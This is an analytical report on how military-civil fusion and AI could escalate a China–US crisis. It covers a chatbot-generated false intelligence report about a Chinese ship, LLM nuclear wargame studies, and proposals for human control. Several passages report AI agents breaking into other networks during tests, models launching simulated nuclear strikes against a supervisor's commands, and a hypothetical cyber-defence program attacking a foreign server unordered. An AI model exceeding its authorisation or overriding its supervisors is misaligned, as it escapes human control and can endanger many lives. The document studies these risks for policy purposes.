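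If that statement is true, Iran attacked a civilian building partly because it did not know what the building was used for. This is good evidence that uncertainty can lead an attacker to choose more targets, but it does not support the nuclear part of the argument. There is no public sign that Washington saw the strikes as an attack on its nuclear deterrent, and Iran had no nuclear weapons to follow them up with.

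The law does little to bar such attacks. Hathaway, Khan and Revkin explain in *The Dangerous Rise of “Dual-Use” Objects in War* that international law has no "dual-use" category. An object is either civilian or a military objective, so a data centre that does some work for an army can become a lawful target. The attacker must still weigh the harm to civilians.

### Why planners might assume the worst

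In a security dilemma, each side arms itself to feel safer, which threatens the other, and both end up less safe. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that this is worst when attacking is easier than defending and the equipment for one looks like the equipment for the other. A country can reassure its neighbours by building fortresses, which are useless for invasion, but not by building tanks, even if it wants them only for defence. If attack also has the advantage, a peaceful government has almost no way to protect itself without looking aggressive.

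Tristan Volpe has applied this idea to technology that also has civilian uses. *Dual Use Deception* (2023), which Volpe wrote with Jane Vaynman, separates two properties of a technology. Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. Integration is how widely it has spread through both the armed forces and the civilian economy.

Military and civilian uses of AI are hard to tell apart and highly integrated. Nobody can look at a chip and tell whether it will recommend films or search for missile launchers, and both armies and businesses use enormous numbers of chips. Military-civil fusion is a policy of increasing this integration. It probably also makes military and civilian uses slightly harder to tell apart, because common standards remove some of the visible differences between their equipment.

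Planners will not necessarily assume the worst. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, which Acton examines in detail, some American officials did and others did not. American intelligence never detected a Soviet nuclear warhead in Cuba. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, argued that if the Soviet missiles there had nuclear warheads, planners had to assume that the aircraft did too. President Kennedy doubted this in the case of the MiG-21 fighters, and he was right. But the Central Intelligence Agency classified a group of Soviet cruise missiles as conventional, although the Soviet Union had sent about 80 nuclear warheads for them. The American plans for invading Cuba did not account for those warheads.

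Analysts assign nuclear warheads to only a third of DF-26 launchers, so today's estimates are not worst-case. Writing about military-civil fusion is more exaggerated. Herzog and Kunertova (2024), in *NATO and Emerging Technologies*, write that under fusion "there is little distinction between private and government entities", which is hard to reconcile with how few private companies do defence work. Saalman includes the commercial satellite Jilin-1 in a survey of AI in "nuclear and nuclear-related systems". That is reasonable for a broad survey, but a military planner who used the same category would have a very long list of targets.

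Opacity has a similar effect on views of Chinese policy. Cheng finds that uncertainty about the build-up has led some American officials to assume the worst, for example that China has abandoned its no-first-use policy. Officials arguing about policy seem more likely to exaggerate in this way than analysts counting launchers, though the analysts would have much less time in a crisis.

### One supplier, many systems

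Fusion could also create a technical risk unrelated to perception. If civilian companies, conventional forces and nuclear forces all buy the same component, a flaw in it could affect all of them at once.

Suppose China has three links for sending a launch order, and each has a 1% chance of failing in a given week. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail together is one in a million. Now suppose all three use the same commercial software, and a flaw in it accounts for half of each link's failures. The chance rises to about one in 200, which is 5,000 times higher. If this happened in a crisis, leaders in Beijing might think an attack had cut them off from their forces.

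Civilian systems have failed in this way. In July 2024 a faulty update from the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals around the world.

An enemy could also exploit a shared component deliberately. It could buy a copy, look for weaknesses and practise exploiting them, which is much harder with equipment that only one army owns. Even if the enemy only wanted to spy on conventional forces, Chinese engineers who found its code in a component that nuclear units also used could not be sure that was its only aim.

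Shared components also have advantages. Software with millions of users gets far more testing than software with a few hundred, so a serious flaw may be found long before a war. The PLA's preference for Chinese chips and models should also make it harder for the United States to plant a weakness in them, though it concentrates purchases on a few suppliers such as Huawei and DeepSeek.

No public record shows the same commercial component in China's civilian networks and in its nuclear command system, so this risk is an inference. The evidence of commercial products in other nuclear work is better. The Washington Times (2026) reported that China's nuclear weapons laboratory has used Intel processors and that the units that handle warheads rely on American, Swedish, German and French protective suits, masks, oxygen tanks and radiation sensors. The makers include Honeywell, DuPont and 3M. A bad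 batch of sensors could cause an accident or a false alarm about a leak, but it could not launch a missile. China did not need military-civil fusion to get these products, because they are foreign.

### From confusion to nuclear use

Even if outsiders confuse these systems, much else would have to happen before a nuclear war. Kroenig and Massa (2021), in *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?*, make the most complete case that entanglement is not very dangerous. They think theories about it rest on the mistaken idea that a government afraid of losing its nuclear weapons will "use it or lose it" and fire them while it can. Such a government could instead negotiate, retaliate with conventional weapons, send its submarines to sea or move its missiles into tunnels. Starting a nuclear war with the United States would invite the attack it feared.

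Kroenig and Massa add that there is often too little time for this kind of mistake to happen. A bomber flying at 1,000 km/h that appears on radar 100 kilometres away arrives in six minutes. In that time the defender would have to identify it, reach the national leader, get a decision and launch.

They also cite historical cases. In the 1991 Gulf War, the United States attacked Iraq with B-52 bombers and Tomahawk cruise missiles, both of which could carry nuclear weapons, and destroyed much of Iraq's command system. Saddam Hussein did not respond with chemical weapons. In 1999 India bombed Pakistani forces with Mirage 2000s, a type of aircraft with a nuclear role, and Pakistan did not use nuclear weapons.

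The argument about incentives convincingly rebuts the idea that China would start a nuclear war because the United States had bombed a data centre or a few launchers. The historical argument is weaker, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons and, as Kroenig and Massa acknowledge, there has never been a large war between nuclear powers. Mistakes about ambiguous weapons have also caused trouble short of nuclear use. Acton writes that during the 1973 Arab-Israeli war the United States wrongly believed Soviet nuclear warheads were on their way to Egypt, which helped trigger an American nuclear alert.

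Kroenig and Massa's claim that China had no robust early-warning system is also out of date, since China has now acquired much of the equipment for launching on warning. If its silos come to depend on that warning, an incidental attack on a radar would be much more alarming. Kroenig and Massa accept that a frightened state might put its forces on alert or let lower-ranking officers launch without asking, and that this could plausibly cause an accident. Disaster seems more likely to come about that way than through a deliberate first strike.

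Ambiguity might prevent attacks, because American commanders who cannot tell which launchers are nuclear may avoid striking any of them. Kroenig and Massa suggest that China may place nuclear and conventional missiles together for this reason. They also point out that every additional dual-capable missile makes a disarming strike harder.

An American planner who assumes that a Chinese satellite supports nuclear forces knows that attacking it could be escalatory, and may decide not to. A planner who thinks it has no nuclear role is the most likely to hit a nuclear system by accident. This complicates the argument against fusion, which works better if the two governments make different mistakes. American planners might overestimate how much civilian industry supports China's conventional forces and so attack more of it, while underestimating how much it supports the nuclear forces. Chinese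 leaders might then assume that the United States had known what it was hitting.

But Chinese leaders, unlike outsiders, can find out what their own systems do. If a data centre has no nuclear role, they should not see its destruction as an attack on the deterrent, even if the Americans were confused about its purpose. The danger therefore arises only if nuclear forces actually depend on the system, or if Beijing believes that Washington thinks they do.

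The most important question is therefore whether China's nuclear networks are isolated from commercial ones. They probably are to a large extent. China has strong reasons to keep its direct channel for nuclear orders separate, though warnings may be more exposed because they seem to pass through the theatre command posts. But an isolated network can still contain commercial hardware and software, so isolation protects better against the accidental destruction of a nuclear link than against a flaw in a shared component.

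Acton worries more about attacks on military command posts than about attacks on companies. Panda and Acton write in *Why the Pentagon must think harder about inadvertent escalation* that the United States now bases its war plans on cutting an enemy's leaders off from their forces. Their example is North Korea, but Chinese leaders who lost contact with their conventional forces might also wonder whether their nuclear forces would be next.

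### How much fusion adds

The United States has many of the same problems, even though it has no military-civil fusion policy. All its nuclear-capable aircraft also have conventional missions, and it does not use separate bases for the two types of mission. Acton found that the US nuclear command system was coming to rely more on equipment that also serves conventional forces, while cost-cutting since the Cold War had left it with fewer backups. American forces also depend on commercial companies for cloud computing and satellite services. Chinese planners would therefore have the same difficulty telling whether an American data centre serves civilian, conventional or nuclear systems.

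States were already mixing nuclear and conventional systems during the Cold War, according to NSI (2021), an American research company. They often do so because it is cheaper or more convenient.

Ordinary secrecy probably explains more of the uncertainty about China's nuclear forces than military-civil fusion does. The Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, treats entanglement as one part of Chinese ambiguity, alongside the limits of China's no-first-use policy, the number of warheads and a possible move to launch on warning. China could hide all of these even if its civilian and military industries were completely separate.

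Outsiders would struggle to be sure of the purpose of the fast-breeder reactors at Xiapu whatever China's policy was. China could make the reactors less worrying by reporting its stock of separated plutonium to the International Atomic Energy Agency, but it has not done so since 2017.

If Beijing abolished military-civil fusion, the DF-26 could still carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and China's early-warning satellites would be as secret as before. The main difference would be that American planners could plausibly regard fewer civilian companies, satellites and data centres as military. That would matter a great deal to the people who work in them, but less for nuclear stability, unless China's nuclear forces actually use them.

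Military-civil fusion can even make China easier to understand, because outsiders have learned far more about the PLA's use of AI from its public tenders than from its official statements. Beijing's growing secrecy about the policy is reducing that benefit.

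## How AI could make a China–US crisis worse

In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake. This is the best-documented case of AI pushing the United States and China towards a confrontation. It is evidence of how AI errors can spread through a military in a crisis, but because the analyst using the chatbot was American, it is not evidence about military-civil fusion or the PLA's software.

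### The false report about a Chinese ship

CNN broke the story on 18 September 2026. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) is based on four anonymous sources.

*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to examine intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to write up the finding as a standard military intelligence report, which circulated across the armed forces.

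The second use of AI may have done more damage than the first. Most officers would want to check an answer they knew came from a chatbot, but once the claim was in the usual format, they had no obvious reason to doubt it was ordinary analysis.

Two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said military aircraft were already in the air, according to an extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Officials looked more closely at the report only shortly before the operation was due to begin. They found that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, so they called off the operation.

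CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. A government system seems more likely, because the work involved secret intercepts that nobody should type into a public chatbot. That would be more worrying, because an approved tool would have made the mistake.

The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, and Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond either, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

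The Chinese reaction was surprisingly mild. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the state-backed *Global Times*, quoted two Chinese analysts and no government official. Shen Yi of Fudan University called for joint mechanisms to stop technical failures from turning into security crises, and said the mechanisms would not require either country to share its algorithms or military models. Tian Feng, formerly of a research institute at the AI company SenseTime, recommended the traditional practice of checking information against several sources.

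One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war". In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) argues that the incident could have led to human extinction. Both claims seem exaggerated. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship was stuck at sea for weeks until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. Beijing was furious, but there was no fighting. An armed boarding during a war would have been more dangerous than an agreed inspection, especially if the crew had resisted, but China would still have had many responses short of war.

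The incident is worrying mainly because similar ones could happen often. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released a strategy to make the US military an "AI-first" force and promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". Schuler cites CNN's finding that different parts of the military use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the systems' output.

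AI could let more bad reports get past review by increasing the number that analysts write. Suppose, using invented numbers, that analysts write 1,000 reports a week that could each lead to military action, one in 1,000 is badly wrong, and reviewers catch 95% of the bad ones. A bad report would then get through about every 20 weeks. If AI let the same analysts write 10,000 reports a week, one would get through about every two weeks, even if the error rate didn't rise and reviewers stayed as careful with ten times the work.

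### Language models in simulated crises

The chatbot in the ship case only had to identify a cargo. Researchers have also studied how language models choose a country's next move.

In the best-known early experiment, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, make decisions for invented countries while another model described the consequences. The options ranged from trade deals to cyberattacks, invasion and nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that all five showed statistically significant escalation early in the game, sometimes suddenly and with little warning. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, and nuclear use was rare.

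Those models are now several generations old. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a more elaborate experiment with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, two models played the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers, loosely based on the Cold War. Each pair of models met six times and each model also played itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next action, announced a planned action, and then chose its actual one. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne also added accidents. The simulation occasionally replaced a side's choice with a more aggressive one and gave the opponent no sign that this was unintended.

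Each model played 14 times, counting both sides of the game against itself. Payne reports percentages, which correspond to these numbers of games:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Went at least as far as threatening strategic strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2, both through accidents |

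Eight of the 30 options were concessions, and no model chose one in roughly 650 decisions. The most conciliatory option any model chose was to return to the starting position, which happened 45 times.

Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. It used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight with one. Payne acknowledges that only certain scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios could explain some of the difference.

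The models also tended to misjudge an opponent that changed its behaviour. In one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 had repeatedly threatened stronger action than it took. Gemini 3 Flash predicted from this pattern that GPT-5.2 would launch a conventional attack on the last turn, but GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear one. Real intelligence software could fail in the same way, because it would learn a rival's habits mostly from peacetime behaviour.

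A much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), had less alarming results. It tested eight American and Chinese models on multiple-choice questions about 151 scenarios written by experts. The researchers varied the country the model was advising and sometimes added a sentence to raise the pressure. They put every question to each model five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

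In the half of the scenarios that were about escalation, the model could recommend no escalation, or the threat or use of conventional or nuclear force. Nuclear threats and nuclear use together made up 8% of answers from Baidu's ERNIE, the lowest share, and 23% from GLM, another Chinese model, the highest. Nuclear use alone was below 2% for every model, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it. DeepSeek's model recommended nuclear threats in 20% of its answers, almost as often as GLM. Because the model with the lowest share is also Chinese, the results do not suggest that Chinese models are generally more aggressive.

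The country being advised affected the models' choices more than the added pressure did. Models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. The rate for China was just below Britain's. Some of this variation may be reasonable, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. In a small follow-up sample, a quarter of the answers written for China mentioned its no-first-use policy.

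GPT-5.2, which was tested in both experiments, used nuclear weapons in 64% of Payne's games but recommended using them in fewer than 2% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues. This is partly because each game offered many chances to use them. Payne's games lasted almost 16 turns on average, so a 2% chance on each turn would add up to about 27% per game. That is still well below 64%, so most of the difference must come from the design of the experiments. In Payne's games the opponent was usually escalating too, and every game had a winner.

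### What the experiments are worth

A model playing a leader may be acting out a character more than giving advice. Payne described one of the two countries as having a risk-tolerant leader, and a model that follows this instruction will take risks. A simulated country also has no real cities to lose. Small design changes can matter a lot. Jensen and colleagues cite research by Touchent that found some models were much less likely to recommend a nuclear strike when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

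Multiple-choice questions have the opposite fault, because they leave out most of what diplomats do. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject all the options in a sample of questions, the models did so in 12 of 64 answers about escalation. Most of the models' alternatives combined the original options or added conditions to them, so the missing choices probably did not distort the results much.

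A more serious problem is that the study had no human commanders. Neither government is known to be considering putting a language model in charge of a crisis. A real adviser's recommendation would pass through officers, ministers and a leader, any of whom could reject it. Jensen and colleagues also had no human answers for comparison, so their study cannot show whether 23% is high. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) had earlier compared models with national-security experts in a US–China wargame without nuclear options, and found that the models could be more aggressive.

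These experiments are therefore weak evidence that an AI adviser would cause a nuclear war, but much better evidence that its advice would be unreliable. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, all five answers to the same question about escalation agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of these questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek's model, which PLA units have asked contractors to install, did so for 42%.

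An officer who asks only once will see one confident recommendation and no sign that a second attempt might have produced a different one. Asking the same question several times would expose the problem with little effort, but consistent answers would not prove the advice was good. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often. Militaries may also get different results from systems they have adapted with their own documents and instructions, and AI companies have released newer models since both studies.

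### False information

AI could contribute to escalation by giving leaders false information, by leaving them less time to decide, or by taking an action nobody ordered. Only the first has happened in a known incident between the United States and China.

A false report is most dangerous when it matches what its readers already fear. A report that a Chinese ship was carrying nuclear components to the Middle East would have seemed believable during a war with Iran, just as a false missile warning seems more believable in a crisis. AI makes such reports quicker to produce and can make them look more authoritative than the evidence justifies.

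But governments made mistakes of this kind long before modern AI. In 1999, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. The US government said it had misidentified the building because of faulty maps and databases. Large protests followed in China, but the Chinese government did not retaliate militarily.

AI might even prevent some of these mistakes. In late February 2026, a US missile hit an Iranian elementary school. Many critics blamed AI, but *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign who blamed human error. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, investigators found that the military had missed an intelligence analyst's note and that some of its systems did not communicate with each other. Better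 software could help with both problems.

It is still unclear whether AI contributed at all to the mistake. The United States was using it to select targets on a very large scale, which may have left people less time to notice that one target was a school. AI could well reduce the share of reports that are wrong and still increase the number of wrong reports that reach a commander, because it produces so many more reports overall.

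### Compressed time

On the first day of the war with Iran, software produced hundreds of strike coordinates and helped the United States hit more than 1,000 targets, according to a Washington Post report cited by Military Times. That is about one target every minute and a half. If American forces attacked Chinese bases at that rate, Beijing would have very little time to work out whether the strikes were aimed at its conventional or nuclear forces. Diplomats would still need hours or days to agree on a ceasefire.

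Pressure to act quickly could also lead each side to automate because the other has done so. A commander who expects the enemy's software to choose targets in minutes will be reluctant to spend an hour on review, even if it would catch most mistakes.

However, people can make a fatal decision in seconds without AI. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at two American fighter jets within about a minute, hitting one and narrowly missing the other. A legal officer elsewhere in the strike group was one of the first to realise what was happening, after noticing that a supposed enemy missile carried a friendly marking, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. Software that compared the same data more quickly might have prevented the attack.

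AI also probably would not rush the most important decision, how to respond to a possible nuclear attack, because faster staff work would give the leader more time to think. Time pressure therefore seems more dangerous in the conventional stage of a war, when faster strikes could create a nuclear crisis before anyone could negotiate.

### Actions nobody ordered

An AI system is most likely to act without an order in cyber operations. Network attacks happen too quickly for a person to approve every defensive step, so a military has good reason to let software block intruders by itself. A more capable program could trace an intruder to its source and disable the computer there. If that computer was in China and the PLA also used it, an American program would have attacked the Chinese military without any American deciding to.

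There is some evidence that AI agents can go beyond what their operators intended. Biddle reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their software unexpectedly broke into other companies' networks during routine internal tests. Fujimoto and Benz summarise simulations by Xu and colleagues (2025) in which models launched nuclear strikes even against a supervisor's commands, and better reasoning did not eliminate this behaviour.

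In Payne's experiment, a side reached all-out nuclear war three times, twice because of a simulated accident. GPT-5.2 had already chosen a nuclear attack before one of those accidents and a final nuclear warning before the other. An accident is more likely to be catastrophic if both sides are already close to all-out war.

One reason to doubt this path is that it requires the US or Chinese military to give software far more freedom than either is known to have given it. There is no public record of either country letting AI launch a cyberattack without human approval. Countries have also broken into each other's networks for decades, and the victims have hardly ever responded with force. A victim usually needs days to work out who was responsible, and a disabled server creates less pressure to retaliate than the deaths of sailors.

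Automated action is therefore the most speculative of the three dangers. But the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic make it less safe to assume that software will stay within the limits its operators meant to set. A military that authorised a program only to block intruders might find out during a crisis that the program had done more.

### A Taiwan crisis in six steps

The following crisis is invented. It begins with a Chinese announcement that the coast guard will inspect all ships bound for Taiwan.

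1. **The fleet.** The United States sends two aircraft carriers. PLA software combines satellite images with commercial ship and flight data and predicts an American attack within days. The dangerous assumption is that movements reveal intentions, because a fleet sent to deter a war can look just like a fleet sent to fight one. A Chinese intelligence officer could ask what the software would expect to see if Washington only wanted to deter.

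2. **The trucks.** An American analyst asks a chatbot about trucks leaving a DF-26 missile base. It identifies their cargo as nuclear warheads, though they are carrying conventional ones. The analyst's report looks normal, so its readers assume that somebody has checked it. A reviewer could demand the original images and intercepts, as officials eventually did in the ship case, but before the report circulates.

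3. **The alerts.** Washington puts its nuclear bombers on alert because of the report. Beijing moves its missile launchers out of their bases and brings warheads out of storage. Each government assumes that the other is preparing to attack, when it may only be reacting. Either leader could use a hotline to explain what prompted the alert, and could ask the other side to do the same.

4. **The server.** An American cyber-defence program traces an intrusion to a Chinese data centre and disables part of it. Nobody ordered this. The data centre also handles communications for a PLA theatre command, which loses some of its data. American officers had assumed that the program would act only inside their own networks. The best time to stop this was months earlier, when an official could have insisted that the program have no means of attacking other networks. Once it has happened, an American official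 could still admit that it was unintended, though Beijing might not believe it.

5. **The strikes.** After a collision at sea, the two navies start shooting. American software proposes hundreds of targets, including DF-26 launchers that threaten Guam. American commanders assume that the launchers are conventional, while Beijing assumes that the Americans know some of them are nuclear. A commander could remove every doubtful launcher from the list. This would be a hard choice, because some of those launchers might then fire at American bases.

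6. **The warning.** Chinese sensors report missiles heading for the silo fields. The report is false, but it arrives with data missing and real strikes under way. Chinese leaders fear that they must retaliate before the missiles land or lose the ability to retaliate at all. Xi Jinping could wait for the first detonation, which would be easier if he trusted that enough of his mobile missiles would survive.

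Some of the technology in the first step already exists. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a Chinese company, Jing'an, claimed to have tracked more than 100 US warships and dozens of military aircraft in early 2026 by cross-checking ship and flight data. American officials doubt that such companies can penetrate stealth communications, but still worry about them. Others can do similar work. According to Schuler, Anthropic disrupted an Iran-linked user who had used its Claude models to build a program for locating American naval forces from public information.

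Military-civil fusion plays only a small part in this crisis. It could help the PLA obtain the tracking software in the first step, and it makes a shared data centre like the one in the fourth step more likely. The third and sixth steps could have happened during the Cold War. AI makes the most difference in the second and fourth steps, where it creates a false report and an attack that no person intended.

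A chain this long is unlikely to run to its end. If each of the five steps after the first had a 20% chance of following from the one before, the chance of reaching the false warning would be about 0.03%. But once both sides have put their nuclear forces on alert, each later mistake becomes more believable and harder to correct. If the last three steps each had a 50% chance instead, the total would rise to 0.5%, about 16 times higher. These numbers are hypothetical, like the crisis, but they suggest that it is better to stop the chain before the alerts than after them. The second step is the obvious place to stop it, because doing so requires only a reviewer with access to the evidence and time to read it.

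## Agreements and proposals to reduce the risk

After meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). This still appears to be the only point about AI and nuclear weapons that both governments have publicly confirmed. The statement comes from the two governments' accounts of their meeting and has no legal force.

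### What the Lima statement leaves out

The statement covers only authorisation, one of the six stages of a nuclear decision. China and the United States could both still let AI interpret warning data, judge whether an attack was real and draw up the options, as long as a person made the final choice. They could also let software select conventional targets, including DF-26 launchers that might be carrying nuclear warheads. The statement gave neither country a way to check whether the other was complying.

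The commitment required little change from either government, because there was no sign that either planned to let AI order a launch. But a government that fears losing contact with its forces might one day be tempted by a system that retaliates on its own, and the statement rules out such a system.

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France said that humans would control every action critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to make the same commitment. The Lima statement, six months later, covered the decision but not the steps that inform it. It is unclear whether Washington asked for the 2022 wording and Beijing refused.

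China has since gone back to vaguer language. At the United Nations in 2021, it called for human control of "relevant weapon systems", and Saalman points out that its November 2025 white paper used that phrase again instead of explicitly mentioning nuclear weapons. The phrase could cover conventional weapons too, but it lets Beijing decide which systems are relevant. Saalman takes the change as a sign that China's position is ambiguous and could shift. However, officials may simply have reused a standard phrase, and China has not withdrawn what Xi said in Lima.

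| Date | Who | Wording | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | China, at the UN | Human control of "relevant weapon systems" | Undefined |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi | "Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The nuclear decision only |
| November 2025 | China's white paper | Human control of "relevant weapon systems" | Undefined |
| September 2026 | China's account of the Washington summit | "AI must be kept under human control" | All AI, with no mention of weapons |
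| November 2026 | US account of the Shenzhen summit | A human involved in any "major military operation" | Major operations, undefined |

Stated US policy still goes further than the Lima statement. The United States had not withdrawn its 2022 promise as of February 2026, and the defence authorisation act for 2025 states that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear decision. This principle better protects human control over carrying out the decision than over the assessment that precedes it.

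For conventional weapons, the United States calls only for "human judgement" over the use of force, which is a looser standard than human control. The American standard for a B-52 therefore depends on whether the bomber is carrying nuclear or conventional cruise missiles, and a Chinese radar operator cannot tell which it is carrying.

The two governments also disagree about how to make rules for military AI. The United States promoted a voluntary political declaration in 2023 and a "Blueprint for Action" that 63 countries endorsed in 2024. China joined neither. In UN talks on autonomous weapons, it has argued that a legal instrument is needed to decide which ones are acceptable. China has an ordinary reason not to sign rules that its main rival promoted, though it may also favor a treaty because one is unlikely to be agreed. The United States has become less enthusiastic about rules as well,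 and its 2025 AI Action Plan puts competitiveness ahead of regulation.

Chinese officials describe military AI as both a danger and a necessity. Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, told a UN meeting in June 2026 that military AI could raise the risk of miscalculation and that weapons should remain under human control. In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, citing American and Israeli strikes on Iran. Both statements can be sincere, because a government that believes AI is key on the battlefield will want it however worried it is about accidents.

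### Talks and summits in 2026

At their May 2026 meeting in Beijing, Trump and Xi agreed to a new round of government talks on AI. Former American officials argue in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) that the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That prospect also gives Beijing a reason to say very little.

Xi's visit to Washington in late September brought more progress. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost identical but uses the term "AI". The difference is probably cosmetic, though it could matter if American officials decided that an ordinary chatbot's mistake was not a "super intelligence"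 incident.

Public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The idea for the channel came up in a meeting between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who are both economic officials. If their ministries run it, a message about a military accident might take a long time to reach anyone who commands forces. Bessent said before the Shenzhen summit that the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

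Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), records Xi's call for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety and keep AI under human control, but does not mention any such agreement. Neither side has explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

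If Bessent's account is right, the Shenzhen understanding is broader than the Lima statement, because it covers conventional operations. It is also weaker, because a person can be "involved" without being in control. For example, when American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's error, they would have complied with the understanding, because people made every decision.

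The dialogue's next session was due in November. Neither Bessent's remarks after the summit nor the Chinese account mentions that it took place.

Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", a statement Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first endorsed in 1985. The full text, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four short points and does not mention AI.

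According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), the three leaders set out no steps to limit arsenals or manage risks, but China may have shifted its position. Xi's statement before the meeting left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China joins arms control talks. But Trump told Fox News the same morning that the Chinese had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons, so China may not have dropped the condition. A cut of that size would leave the United States with about 1,700 warheads, still almost three times China's estimated stockpile.

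The new dialogues may well not last. Chinese and American officials last held a formal meeting on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and China declined to follow it up because it objected to American arms transfers to Taiwan. China treats talks partly as a favour that it can withdraw. It would be most likely to stop talking during a crisis over Taiwan, when the two governments would most need to talk.

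### The Brookings–Tsinghua proposals

The most specific recent ideas come from an unofficial dialogue that Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have run since 2019. Two participants, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University, published proposals about two weeks before the Washington summit. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes their proposals and reports that neither government had publicly endorsed them.

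Sisson wants only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. She worries that an autonomous program could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and that the victim might not be able to tell whether its rival had ordered the attack.

A rule that no program may attack a nuclear command system without human approval would address automated action, the most speculative of the three paths to escalation. Militaries would give up little by accepting it, since they presumably already want a person to make that decision. But operators cannot make a program follow the rule if they do not know which systems are nuclear. A simpler rule, requiring human approval for any attack outside a country's own networks, would avoid this problem, but militaries would like it less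 because it would slow down cyber defence.

Neither China nor the United States could verify the other's compliance with Sisson's rule. Investigators can sometimes work out what malicious code did and where it came from, but not whether an officer approved its use. The rule would also still allow a human to order the same attack. A complete ban on cyberattacks against nuclear command would be safer, but Washington would find it much harder to accept because American war plans depend so heavily on cutting enemy leaders off from their forces.

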